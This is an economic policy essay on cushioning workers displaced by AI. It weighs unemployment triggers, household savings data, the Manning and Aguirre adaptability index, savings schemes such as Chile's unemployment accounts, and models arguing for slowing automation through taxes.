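Waiting for a trigger keeps costs down, but the delay can be long. Senator Brian Schatz would start an automatic government response once national unemployment had been above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*. Someone who lost a job at the start of those six months would have nearly used up 26 weeks of unemployment benefits when the response began. The higher tiers of Anthropic's framework might take even longer to trigger. American unemployment has reached 10% in only three periods since the Second World War, and a basic income would be considered under the framework only once unemployment rose above its historical peaks.

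Delay would make the payments less useful to the household in the long spell. Leaving aside the taxes that pay for it, $1,000 a month from the first day until the new job removes 30 of the 84 months of harm at a γ of 2. Payments that start six months late still remove 24, because unemployment benefits cover part of the gap until then. Payments that start a year late remove only 12. The translator has no unemployment benefits, so even a six-month delay would do her serious damage. Congress could make late payments retroactive, but a lump sum in month twelve would come too late to help a household avoid eviction in month nine.

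A national trigger might also miss the problem. If all 300,000 workers in an occupation lost their jobs at once, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 points. Quartz's *OpenAI's policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* cites an early 2026 Goldman estimate that AI had raised unemployment by 0.16% over the previous year. If that means percentage points, it is about 270,000 people, too few to activate a trigger set at 5.5%. Displaced workers who quickly take much worse jobs don't raise the unemployment rate.

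Bores's triggers are better in this respect, since falling wages in one sector could start the payments even if national unemployment stayed low. But the government's detailed figures on wages by occupation come out once a year and combine three years of surveys, so they would be slow to show a sudden collapse. And although nobody would need to prove that AI took Joe's job, measuring "AI-driven" productivity would require officials to separate AI's effect on output across the whole economy from the effects of everything else.

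Faster data would help, and Anthropic wants AI companies and the firms that use AI to report how it affects their workforces. A lower threshold would help too, but an ordinary recession might then trigger the payments by mistake. Much of the money would go to people who had kept their jobs, though the unemployed would need it as much as if AI had displaced them. The government can also move quickly once it decides to pay. In 2020, the first stimulus payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after Congress approved them, while many states took months to set up the emergency extensions of unemployment benefits.

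## The case that most exposed workers can carry themselves, and what savings data say

Most of the money in a universal payment goes to people who still have their jobs. A cheaper option is to help only the displaced workers who have little to live on and let the rest live on their savings. The difference in cost depends on how many exposed workers have saved enough.

The economist Martin Beraja argued in 2023 that language models threaten better-paid workers than robots did. These workers have savings and can change jobs more easily, so he thought governments had less reason to intervene than they had with robots. His argument fits a model he built with Nathan Zorzi, in which governments have reason to intervene because displaced workers can't borrow.

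Beraja was right that the most exposed workers tend to be well paid. Studies consistently find that AI exposure is highest in higher-income occupations that require education beyond high school, according to the review in Manning and Aguirre (2026), *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* It is less clear that these workers have enough cash to support themselves while out of work, or that they would find comparable jobs. Savings would also help mainly during the gap between jobs, since they do little to make up for a lasting pay cut.

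### Whether earlier programmes helped

Workers without savings might still need help, but some conservatives doubt that government programmes provide it. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Gramm and Solon (2026) argue that past efforts to help displaced workers did little for them and slowed their move into new jobs. Phil Gramm once chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Michael Solon is a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute.

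Their main example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which has served more than five million people since 1962. They cite government studies in which participants went back to work more slowly than other displaced workers and earned no more afterwards. But people who find a job in the first month have no reason to enrol, so participants were likely to do worse even if the programme helped them. The training also delayed their return to work.

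Benjamin Hyman avoided much of this problem in a 2018 study by using the random assignment of petitions to investigators. He estimated that workers in the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers outside it. The programme's wage insurance for older workers also raised employment. Equitable Growth looked at the same history and wants to improve such help rather than abandon it, with training for jobs that employers are trying to fill and better data on where displacement is happening.

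Gramm and Solon also cite a 1988 study of unemployment insurance by Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer, which found that each extra week of benefits lengthened unemployment by as much as a day. On that estimate, 13 extra weeks would keep someone out of work for up to 13 more days. Most of the money would therefore go to people who would have been unemployed anyway, which is the purpose of insurance. Some of the extra time is also a liquidity effect, not moral hazard.

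They also point out that labour force participation among able-bodied people in the poorest fifth of households fell from 68% in 1967 to 36%, while welfare spending rose sharply. This is weak evidence that welfare caused the fall, because a household whose members stop working for any reason is likely to end up in the poorest fifth.

Gramm and Solon want the government to provide a national AI system that would assess unemployed people's aptitudes, train them individually and match them with vacancies, combined with a work requirement. Better matching could shorten the job search, and the system would probably cost far less than most alternatives. But it wouldn't pay Joe's rent while he looked for work, and it would help less when employers were hiring few people, as in late 2026.

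### An index of workers' capacity to adapt

Manning and Aguirre tested whether exposed workers are better placed to cope with losing a job. All the figures below come from the January 2026 version of their paper, which covers 356 occupations and 95.9% of the American workforce. A later version covers 300 occupations. They measure an occupation's exposure as roughly the share of its tasks that a worker could do in half the time with a language model. Tasks that would also need extra software count half.

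They scored each occupation on four things:

- **Liquid wealth.** This is the median for workers in the occupation, taken from a Census Bureau survey. It equals total wealth minus unsecured debts, such as credit card balances, and minus equity in homes, businesses and vehicles.
- **Transferable skills.** An occupation scores higher if its skills and activities resemble those of other occupations, especially large and growing ones.
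- **Local jobs.** This is the density of employment in the areas where people in the occupation work.
- **Age.** A larger share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score, because older workers tend to have more trouble finding a new job.

For wealth, they used the logarithm of the median, so a rise from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as a rise from $10,000 to $100,000. That is sensible, since the first few thousand dollars matter most to someone without a wage. They then expressed each measure as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and combined the four:

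average score = (z for wealth + z for skills + z for local jobs − z for age) / 4

Finally, they ranked the occupations by this average. A final score of 30% means that the average worker in an occupation is better placed than 30% of American workers.

Suppose workers in one occupation are one standard deviation wealthier than average, but their skills are one standard deviation less transferable. They live in areas with an average number of jobs, and the share of older workers is one standard deviation above average. Averaging the four scores gives (1 − 1 + 0 − 1)/4, or −0.25, so the occupation scores below average despite its workers' wealth. Similarly, accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers rank only moderately among highly exposed occupations because, although their savings are high, their skills are specialised or their workforce is older.

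Exposure has a correlation of 0.50 with the full index, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with liquid wealth is 0.59, the strongest of the four. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, the figures would be about 18.5 million and 9.3 million. So exposed workers are better placed to adapt than other workers, as Beraja expected.

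His claim that they move between jobs more easily has less support. Exposure correlates with transferable skills at only 0.23, and exposed occupations have slightly more older workers. Highly educated workers may also have more pay to lose. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Braga in which displacement cut wages by 20% for people with bachelor's degrees but only 3% for high school dropouts. But a Swedish study they cite found smaller losses among the better educated. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) describes research showing that mass layoffs in Israel were particularly damaging for older and higher-income workers.

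The 6.1 million workers with high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt mostly do clerical work. They include 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, excluding legal, medical and executive ones. About 86% of the group are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. Their share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many administrators.

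The size of this group depends on the cutoff, which is 25%. Receptionists, insurance claims clerks, interpreters and tax preparers all score just above it, at 29% or 30%. Including them would enlarge the group by 1.3 million people, or more than a fifth.

### What an occupation's score leaves out

Insurance claims and policy processing clerks score 30%. If that is Ruth and Joe's occupation, they have the same score, although her savings would last a year and his a week. The index uses the median worker's wealth, and half of the workers in any occupation have less than that. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that two software developers can have very different savings.

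The scores are also relative. Half of all workers score above the median by definition, however little the median worker has saved. A worker with an above-median score is therefore better prepared for a job loss than most workers, but might still not be well prepared.

Manning and Aguirre weighted the four parts of the index equally for simplicity, and they say that the parts may not matter equally. Their main results held up when they built the index in other ways, though the scores of individual occupations are more sensitive to the method. Equal weighting is a drawback for someone deciding who needs cash, because only one of the four parts measures money that workers could use to pay rent. An occupation made up of young people in big cities can score well even if most of them have no savings.

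The measure of transferable skills is the part of the index most likely to fail if AI spreads quickly. It uses government projections of employment growth to 2034 to weight occupations, so one expected to shrink by 20% gets four-fifths of the weight it would have had with no change. If AI displaced clerks, receptionists and bookkeepers together, the jobs most like each group's own would also be disappearing. Manning and colleagues say the index may be most informative when displacement is fairly isolated.

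### How many workers have a buffer

Surveys of households show how many well-paid people have little cash. The Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments* gives results from its 2025 household survey, in which 55% of adults said they had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses. Another 15% could have managed by borrowing, selling things or using other savings. The remaining 30% couldn't have covered three months by any of these means. The share with three months set aside was 59% in 2021, and it varies widely between groups:

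| Family income | Share with three months saved | Age | Share with three months saved | Race or ethnicity | Share with three months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 21% | 18–29 | 37% | Black | 38% |
| $25,000–$49,999 | 39% | 30–44 | 49% | Hispanic | 43% |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 55% | 45–59 | 55% | White | 61% |
| $100,000 or more | 75% | 60 and over | 71% | Asian | 68% |

Income makes the largest difference, which supports Beraja. But a quarter of adults in families with incomes of at least $100,000 a year don't have a three-month fund. If the same share of the 26.5 million highly exposed workers in the better-placed occupations lack one, that is 6.6 million people. If the 6.1 million in the worst-placed occupations save like families with incomes between $25,000 and $100,000, 2.7 to 3.7 million of them lack one. So there may be about twice as many workers without a three-month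 fund in the better-placed occupations as in the worst-placed ones.

That estimate is rough because family income is an imperfect guide to occupation. Many people in the better-placed occupations have family incomes below $100,000, and accounting for them would raise the number. The estimate still suggests that a programme limited to vulnerable occupations would miss most of the exposed workers who have little cash.

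Age matters too, since AI may hit junior staff first. A 27-year-old programmer can earn a high salary but have had only a few years to save, perhaps while paying off student loans. In the latest Survey of Consumer Finances, the youngest families' wealth fell over three years, while families headed by someone aged 75 or over became the wealthiest group (ABC News, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026).

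### Whether three months is enough

The household in the earlier calculation spends $4,000 a month, so a three-month fund would be $12,000. Benefits of $1,600 a month leave it $2,400 short, and the fund would cover that shortfall for five months, nearly enough for the short, six-month spell of unemployment. In the long spell of 18 months, keeping up its spending would take $50,400, about four times the fund.

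The same three months of savings run out sooner for someone on a high salary, because unemployment insurance replaces a smaller share of their pay. A programmer in California who spends $8,000 a month and has saved $24,000 would receive the state's maximum benefit of about $1,950 a month. She would have to draw the other $6,050 from her savings each month, so they would last four months instead of five. She could cut back more easily than a poorer household if much of her spending went to travel and restaurants, but not if most of it went to a mortgage and child care.

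Actual bank balances look worse than the answers about three-month funds. The 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances found a median of $8,200 in families' transaction accounts, which include current and savings accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Have $62,900 in Cash on Average* (2026). The average of $62,900 is a poor guide to a typical family's balance because a few rich families pull it up. In 2022 the median was $8,000 overall, $900 in the lowest income bracket and $111,600 in the highest, Bankrate reports.

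The median balance rose 2.5% in three years. Inflation averaged 3.6% a year over that period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), so the median balance lost about 8% of its purchasing power, even though median income rose 7% after inflation. The Federal Reserve also sees signs of financial stress among a growing subset of families.

Even $8,200 would help a great deal if a household could hold on to it. If the household in the long spell kept all of it for the 12 months after its benefits ended, it could spend about $1,680 a month instead of $1,000. At a γ of 2, its harm would fall from 84 months of normal consumption to 65. But it would first have to live on $1,600 a month for six months without touching the money or knowing how long it would be out of work.

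Bank records show a similar pattern. In 2019 the JPMorgan Chase Institute, the bank's research arm, estimated from customers' accounts that families needed about six weeks of take-home pay in liquid assets to cope with a fall in income and a jump in expenses at the same time. About 65% of families had less. Such records can miss accounts at other banks, but they don't depend on people's memory or optimism.

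### Wealth that people can't spend

In the Federal Reserve's household survey, 55% of adults said they had three months of expenses saved, but only 50% said they could pay a $2,000 expense right away from savings, and only 38% said they could pay $5,000. These answers seem inconsistent, because few families can live for three months on less than $5,000. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people may be counting retirement funds, which they would use if they lost their job but not for an ordinary emergency. If so, fewer than 55% of adults have three months of expenses in cash.

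Many well-paid households keep most of their wealth in forms that are hard to spend. Greg Kaplan, Giovanni Violante and Justin Weidner called them the wealthy hand-to-mouth in 2014. They estimated that about a third of American households lived hand-to-mouth, and that roughly two-thirds of those owned a house, a retirement account or other assets that were hard to turn into cash. Saving this way can be sensible, because an employer may match pension contributions and a larger deposit on a house means a smaller mortgage, whereas cash in a current account earns almost nothing.

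In the Federal Reserve's survey, 89% of non-retirees with family incomes of at least $100,000 held a tax-favoured retirement account, compared with 15% of those with incomes under $25,000. Owners can usually withdraw the money after a layoff, but a 45-year-old who takes out $10,000 generally pays a 10% penalty as well as income tax, so at a 12% tax rate she keeps $7,800. Among people who had been laid off in the previous year, 9% had cashed out retirement money, compared with 4% of others. They were only slightly more likely to have borrowed from an account (6% compared with 5%).

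These low figures could mean that most laid-off workers found other ways to cope, or that they had no account to draw on. Treating a worker's whole balance as a buffer would be a mistake, because someone who spends it at 50 will have less to live on at 70.

Manning and Aguirre describe their measure of liquid wealth as readily accessible, but their definition subtracts home equity and not retirement accounts. Some of the 0.59 correlation between exposure and liquid wealth may therefore reflect pensions. An index that counted only bank balances might show a weaker link, though probably still a positive one, since better-paid people also have more in the bank.

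Home equity is even harder to use. Lenders want proof of income before they lend against a house, so an owner has to arrange a credit line before losing the job. Even then, the bank can freeze or reduce the line, as many did in 2008. Selling takes months and costs several percent of the price. If AI displaced many well-paid workers in the same city at once, some of them would also be selling while house prices were falling.

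### Fear of AI and plans to save

Workers who see a layoff coming could save more beforehand. Economists call this precautionary saving, and it would strengthen Beraja's argument over time. Early evidence suggests the opposite. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* reports that the share of workers who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025. Among respondents with doctorates, it rose from zero to 14%.

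*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses the same survey to examine saving. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the next year rose from 11% to 21%. After allowing for income, age and other differences, workers worried about AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less.

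The cost of living seems to have mattered more. In 2025, about 41% of workers said they couldn't afford the same goods and services they had bought the year before. Of these workers, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of other workers. Having both worries was associated with nearly twice the effect of struggling with prices alone.

Some people might want a larger buffer but be unable to afford one. Others might expect to lose their jobs soon and plan to live on their savings, which would be a sensible way to smooth consumption. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that worried workers may already have been in financial distress or expected to be. Each explanation has a different implication. If high prices are the obstacle, telling people to save more won't help, but a subsidy might.

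The survey can't settle the matter. Its panel has about 1,300 household heads, so at most about 130 could have been worried about AI in 2025. It measured expectations, and people don't always do what they expect. It also counted only money that people planned to save "rather than invest or spend", so a worker who moved $200 a month from a savings account into shares would appear to be saving less.

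### Whether savings can grow in time

A household that takes home $4,000 a month and saves 5% of it would need five years to save three months' pay. If the government matched every dollar saved, it would take two and a half years. Many low-income families don't have $200 a month to save, and the layoffs that chief executives expect could come before then.

Matched savings accounts have had modest results. In SaveUSA, a randomised trial in New York and Tulsa in the early 2010s, low-income people who kept part of their tax refund in a savings account for a year received a 50% match of up to $500. After three and a half years, the programme had raised participants' average savings by about $500, which would last Joe half a week. A match also rewards people who would have saved anyway, unless the government restricts it to those with low incomes.

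The federal government is due to start a larger match in 2027, the Saver's Match, which will add up to $1,000 a year to lower-income workers' savings. The money goes into retirement accounts, however, which are the wrong place to keep money for rent. The 2022 law that created the match also lets employers offer, alongside their pension plans, emergency savings accounts that workers can draw on without a penalty. A worker's own contributions can bring the balance to only about $2,500, and many employers don't offer the accounts.

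Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues propose a broader effort to increase household savings, so that workers own some of the capital that AI makes more valuable. They would direct it at people who own little, as a complement to other policies. The idea makes sense over several decades, but replacing a wage takes a lot of capital. At a 5% return, $100,000 would bring Joe $5,000 a year, about a tenth of his old pay.

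In countries where people already have substantial savings, Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues would let them withdraw perhaps a third early once the government declared a significant and prolonged unemployment event. Someone with $60,000 could then take out $20,000, as much as Joe lost in wages over 20 weeks. This could get cash to people much faster than new saving, but like other national triggers, it could miss the collapse of a single occupation. Early withdrawals could also leave people poor in old age. Chile let workers make three emergency withdrawals from their pensions in 2020 and 2021, and millions emptied their accounts.

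### Chile's unemployment accounts

Chile has also tried compulsory savings for unemployment. Since 2002, new employees have had an individual account to draw on if they lose their job. For a worker on a permanent contract, 2.2% of pay normally goes into the account, and the employer pays another 0.8% into a shared fund, which the government also supports. If the account is too small, an eligible worker can draw on the shared fund.

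People who spend their own savings have a reason to find work quickly, because they keep whatever is left. In 2011, Gonzalo Reyes Hartley, Jan van Ours and Milan Vodopivec found evidence of this in Chile. The timing of returns to work was consistent with moral hazard among people drawing on the shared fund, but not among those living on their own accounts. Workers who qualify for the shared fund may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a perfect test.

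But the accounts grow slowly. At 2.2% of pay, it takes nearly four years to save one month's wages. After five years, Joe would have about $5,700, less than six weeks' wages. Someone who loses a job every two years would never build up much, and young workers would start with nothing. This is why Chile needs its shared fund, which is ordinary unemployment insurance. Higher contributions would fill the accounts faster but leave hand-to-mouth households with less to live on.

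Another option, proposed by Joseph Stiglitz and Jungyoll Yun in 2005, is to let unemployed workers draw on their future public pensions and make up the difference once they are back at work. That would get around the borrowing constraint without anyone having to save first. Even a modest loan can prevent much of the harm, as in the earlier calculation. But a worker whose new job paid much less would find it harder to repay, and a 60-year-old would have little time to do so.

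### Private insurance and finding those in need

Private insurance against job loss could in principle protect people before they have had time to save, since coverage can start within months. But insurers already stay out of this market because the people most likely to lose their jobs are the most eager to buy it. AI is likely to make this problem worse, since some workers will know that their firm is testing software to replace them.

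British banks sold millions of policies that were supposed to cover loan payments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many buyers didn't need the cover or, like some of the self-employed, could never have claimed for unemployment. The banks paid about £38 billion in compensation. Better regulation might prevent such mis-selling, but it wouldn't make the insurance cheap.

If savings and private insurance can't cover everyone, governments have to find those who need help. Manning and colleagues suggest using measures like theirs to decide who is eligible for some programmes. This would be quick, because officials would need to know only a worker's occupation, and it suits decisions such as where to open a training centre. It works badly for cash payments, because an office clerk with a wealthy partner would qualify, while a marketing manager who had just spent all her savings on a house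 would not.

Checking bank balances would be more accurate, but it would penalise people for saving. The Federal Reserve notes that asset limits deter some disabled people from saving, because they would lose benefits. With a limit of $2,000, Joe would qualify at once, while Ruth would first have to spend $50,000 that she had put aside for this situation. A higher limit of perhaps six months' expenses would reduce that penalty, but it would also make many more people eligible, including many of the better-paid workers who were supposed to rely on their own savings.

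## The case for slowing automation while workers find new jobs

The remedies so far leave the pace of layoffs unchanged. Another option is to slow it. If insurers replaced their claims handlers over ten years instead of two, some would retire, others would leave by choice, and the rest would face less competition for each opening. But customers would wait longer for cheaper insurance.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show that slowing automation while workers find new jobs can make an economy more efficient, so that even a government indifferent to inequality would want to do it.

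### Why firms can automate too fast

The model has two kinds of occupation. Firms can automate one kind, which lowers wages there and raises them in the other, because the two complement each other. Workers in the automated occupations therefore want to move. But chances to move come up at random, some movers spend time unemployed or retraining, and all movers permanently lose some productivity because some of their skills don't transfer.

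A displaced worker's income falls at first and then partly recovers, so the worker would like to borrow against later pay. If the household can't borrow and has few savings, a dollar now is worth much more to it than a dollar later.

Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow freely. Suppose that a little more automation costs displaced workers $100 this year but adds $120 to their income in three years. At 2% interest, an investor would value that $120 at $113 today and accept the trade. But for a household that lives on $1,600 a month now and will live on $3,400 a month in three years, the $120 is worth only $56 today if γ is 1.

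When a firm automates, it changes other people's wages but ignores that effect, which economists call a pecuniary externality. Such effects usually do no overall damage, because the money one person loses goes to someone else. Automation does cause overall damage here, because displaced workers lose income when money is worth most to them. A tax on automation moves some of their later income to that period.

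The efficiency argument for slowing automation depends on workers being slow to change occupations and having limited ability to borrow. If they could change occupations at once, their pay would drop to its new level and stay there, so they would have no higher future income to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they would value future dollars as investors do. The argument therefore covers only the temporary part of the loss. A government might also slow automation to spare workers a permanent pay cut, but that would be redistribution.

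In the simplest version of the model, the government can avoid making anyone worse off by taxing automation and slowing the movement of displaced workers into other occupations, which protects wages in those occupations. Because governments can't control that movement so precisely, Beraja and Zorzi use only the tax in their numerical version, and some people end up worse off.

### How much slower, and who gains

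Beraja and Zorzi fitted the numerical version of their model to the United States from 1980, when routine occupations employed 56% of workers. In the model, unemployment benefits replace 40% of pay, nobody can borrow, and about 32% of workers are hand-to-mouth. Wages in the automated occupations eventually fall about 36% below wages in the others, and half of that gap opens in 15 years.

Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax and 22 years under the best policy. That policy taxes investment in automation. The rate starts at about 5%, peaks at 6.5% to 7% after a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

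| Group | Main estimate | With less liquid wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% | +0.91% |
| Other workers | −0.19% | −0.22% |
| New generations | −0.08% | −0.11% |
| Total | +0.20% | +0.24% |

The percentages are changes in welfare, measured in consumption. A gain of 0.80% is as good as spending 0.80% more every year, or $384 for a household that spends $48,000 a year. The total is positive even though Beraja and Zorzi weighted people's welfare so that the government gains nothing from redistribution. The published total of 0.20% replaces the 4% reported in a 2022 working paper version of the study.

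The right-hand column assumes that households hold 30% less liquid wealth. More of them then run out of cash, which only slightly strengthens the case for slowing automation.

### What a shock lasting a few years would change

Automation that takes decades gives many workers time to change occupation or retire. In the model, about 10% of workers initially change occupation each year. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to move, about four in five would have changed occupation at least once after 16 years, but only about a quarter after three. Over a quarter of the original workers would also retire within 16 years, compared with about 6% within three.

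A fast shock would therefore affect many more people before they moved. Beraja and Zorzi report that the gains from slowing automation are larger when the wage gap opens faster than it did historically, but they don't say by how much.

A 7% tax would do little to delay an investment that halves a firm's costs, so slowing a fast shock could take a much heavier tax, which would reduce output more. Beraja also doubted that the argument for slowing automation applied well to language models, because the workers they threaten tend to have more savings.

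It is also uncertain whether AI will displace people quickly. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, describe conditions under which displacement could be gradual for years and then sudden. In their opening example, a firm produces most per worker at this size:

n = 1.75 / (1 − q) − 1

Here q measures how well a firm's members coordinate. The best firm size is six when q is 0.75, the value for most humans in the example, and 34 when q is 0.95. At 1 there is no limit. AI agents that are skilled but coordinate badly work best in firms alongside people, where they displace workers gradually. If their q passed 1, a giant firm of AI agents could undercut many human firms at once. Imas and colleagues stress that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and they consider today's AI agents fairly poor at coordinating.

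*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a different kind of sudden shock, in which AI "workers" costing 70% of the human wage start applying for jobs in a market of 300 people and 25 firms. Unemployment immediately jumps 8.3 percentage points above what it would otherwise have been. The difference shrinks to 2.9 points by the middle of the run and ends at 4.5. The simulation uses invented parameters and wages that never adjust, so the sizes of these effects mean little for a real economy. But it is plausible that the effect would be largest early on, when many people are searching for work at the same time.

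### The queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, asks what happens if the same amount of automation arrives sooner. In both of his scenarios, AI eventually takes over 35% of work. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% of that level in 14.6 years in one scenario and in 4.4 years in the other. Displaced workers have to pass through a system of training, job counselling and placement that can handle only so many people a year. The number who get through each year is:

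M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the system's yearly capacity, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which people would get through without crowding. Levy Yeyati uses American training records to set ρ at 1.26 a year, which means people would take about nine and a half months on average. In his main case, the yearly capacity is 2.6% of the workforce, or about 4.5 million people in the United States. If 7 million were in the queue, the average time would rise to about 22 months.

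Some workers give up and leave the labour force for disability benefits or early retirement. The share of displaced workers who do so is 8% in the slow transition, a figure Levy Yeyati took from survey data, and 26% in the fast one. In a labour force of 170 million, the difference would be nearly 10 million people, although the amount of automation is the same in both.

When a firm lays off workers, it ignores how much longer workers from other firms will take to find jobs as a result. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker costs the others looking for work a total of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. A firm could therefore substantially reduce the cost to these workers by delaying layoffs, but it has no incentive to do so.

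The model's weakest point is its capacity figure, which Levy Yeyati chose as a scenario. Most people find work without formal training, so the figure has to cover every route back to a job. The main federal programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. If the true capacity were twice as large, the cost to others of a layoff at the peak would drop from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31.

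### What a fast shock does to savings

Levy Yeyati's model leaves out household savings, so it misses part of the harm from a longer wait. With a $12,000 fund and six months of benefits, the household from the earlier calculation could keep up its old spending for five months. It would have to live on $1,000 a month for three and a half months if the worker took nine and a half months to find a job, and for 16 months if the search took 22.

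People usually judge whether their savings are large enough by how long a job search takes in normal times. When many people lose their jobs at once, searches take longer, so a three-month fund covers less of the search. Family members are also less able to help, because a brother who might have lent money or a partner in the same line of work may be out of a job too. People who lose their jobs in a recession also lose more in earnings.

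Asset prices might fall at the same time. If an early withdrawal from a retirement account would have left a 45-year-old with $7,800, a 30% fall in share prices would reduce that to $5,460. Share prices are closely linked to AI at the moment. The economist Josh Bivens argues in his *AI briefing* for the Economic Policy Institute that stock market wealth has supported total spending more than AI investment has, and that it is the more fragile of the two. But shares might rise if AI displaced workers because it was very profitable. House prices are more likely to fall where layoffs are concentrated, because displaced owners would be selling to neighbours who feared for their own jobs.

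Slower automation would ease these problems, but it would help a household much more if it also shortened the job search. For the household in the long spell, with no savings and a γ of 2, keeping the old job for three more years would reduce the harm from 84 months of normal consumption to 78. If the search also took six months instead of 18, the harm would fall to 44 months.

If it acted on the warning, the household could also save $7,200 in those three years by putting aside 5% of its pay. But in the Boston Fed's survey, workers worried about AI were more likely than others to expect to save less. Once layoffs begin, cutting spending to build a buffer is prudent for one household, but if millions do it in the same month, shops and restaurants lose sales and may lay off staff.

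### When layoffs reduce other firms' sales

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model around these lost sales. Every firm in an industry decides how many tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm the wage minus the cost of the AI, but it also reduces the whole industry's sales by:

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

Here w is the worker's wage, η (eta) is the share of lost pay that the worker recovers through a new job or benefits, and λ (lambda) is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. If the industry has N equal firms, a firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of the loss.

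Suppose AI can do Joe's $1,000-a-week job for $300, saving his employer $700 a week. Joe recovers 30% of his pay, so he loses $700 a week, half of which he would have spent on the industry's products (λ = 0.5). The industry therefore loses $350 a week in sales. Ten firms share that loss equally, so his employer loses only $35 and gains $665 overall, whereas the ten firms together gain $350. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so the firms eventually stop, but by then they have automated almost twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

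An agreement among firms to limit automation would not last, because each firm does better by automating, whether or not its rivals do. A tax of $315 a week on each automated job would solve the problem by charging the firm for the sales its rivals lose as a result.

Payments to displaced workers also shrink the spillover, because they raise η. If benefits replaced half of Joe's pay, the loss to rivals would fall from $315 a week to $225, and at 75% it would be about $113. In this model, unemployment insurance and wage insurance therefore achieve part of what the tax would, as long as funding them doesn't reduce other people's spending.

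A basic income works differently because Joe gets it whether or not he has a job. It raises the industry's sales, but the industry still loses the same $350 when Joe loses his wage. Firms therefore have as much reason to automate as before, although the people they displace are better off than they would be without a basic income.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the model assumes this result. He says a basic income would let people retrain, start businesses or hold out for a better job, all of which would raise η. That is possible, but recipients in the OpenResearch trial did not find better jobs.

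A better reply is that the taxes that pay for a basic income reduce the loss in spending. With a 25% tax on wages, a worker who loses a $1,000 wage also stops paying $250 in tax. Take-home pay falls by $750 instead of $1,000, so the industry loses fewer sales. This works only if the government borrows to replace the missing revenue, because if it cuts everyone's basic income instead, the spending is lost anyway.

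### Whether total spending would fall

The model covers one industry and one period, and in its main version firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If owners buy some of those products with the money they save on wages, the spillover shrinks. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can raise or lower household consumption, depending partly on how widely people share in its profits and whether workers can move into skilled jobs. Bayraktar places the current American economy near the boundary between the two outcomes.

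*Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, goes further. It argues that even very capable AI would not cause a lasting shortage of spending, because producing more generates more income and central banks can add money if spending falls short. That seems likely to be right over a decade, but it is less reassuring over a year or two. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* warns that government budgets and central banks may react too slowly to a short-term disruption. Lower interest rates would help Joe only if they led someone to hire him before his savings ran out.

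Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits. With American unemployment at 4% in November 2026, displacement is far below the scale their argument requires.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) presents a related model in which the remedy is temporary. In a city where law firms, accountants and design studios already use AI, each firm can keep a salaried team to work with it or replace much of the team with AI that it pays for by use. Keeping the team earns more on each sale, but salaries don't fall when sales do. Workers spend most of their salaries in the city, while AI fees leave it. If all the firms keep their teams, local spending is high enough to support them. If they all automate, local spending is too low for any one firm to profit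 from rebuilding its team, even though every firm would earn more if they all did.

In such a city, a temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams would be enough to bring the teams back. California's electric car rules already require a similar payment, since carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. Once all the teams were back, each firm would want to keep its own, and the payments could stop. This result depends on clients paying extra for work that people have checked and tailored. If AI alone served clients just as well, the firms would be back in the layoff trap, where a tax has to last as long as displaced workers are short of income.

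### What slower automation would cost

Slowing automation postpones higher productivity for everyone. In Levy Yeyati's main estimate, the productivity gain must be at least 7.2% for the faster transition to be worthwhile. The minimum rises to 12% if he counts only market output and gives no value to people's time outside work.

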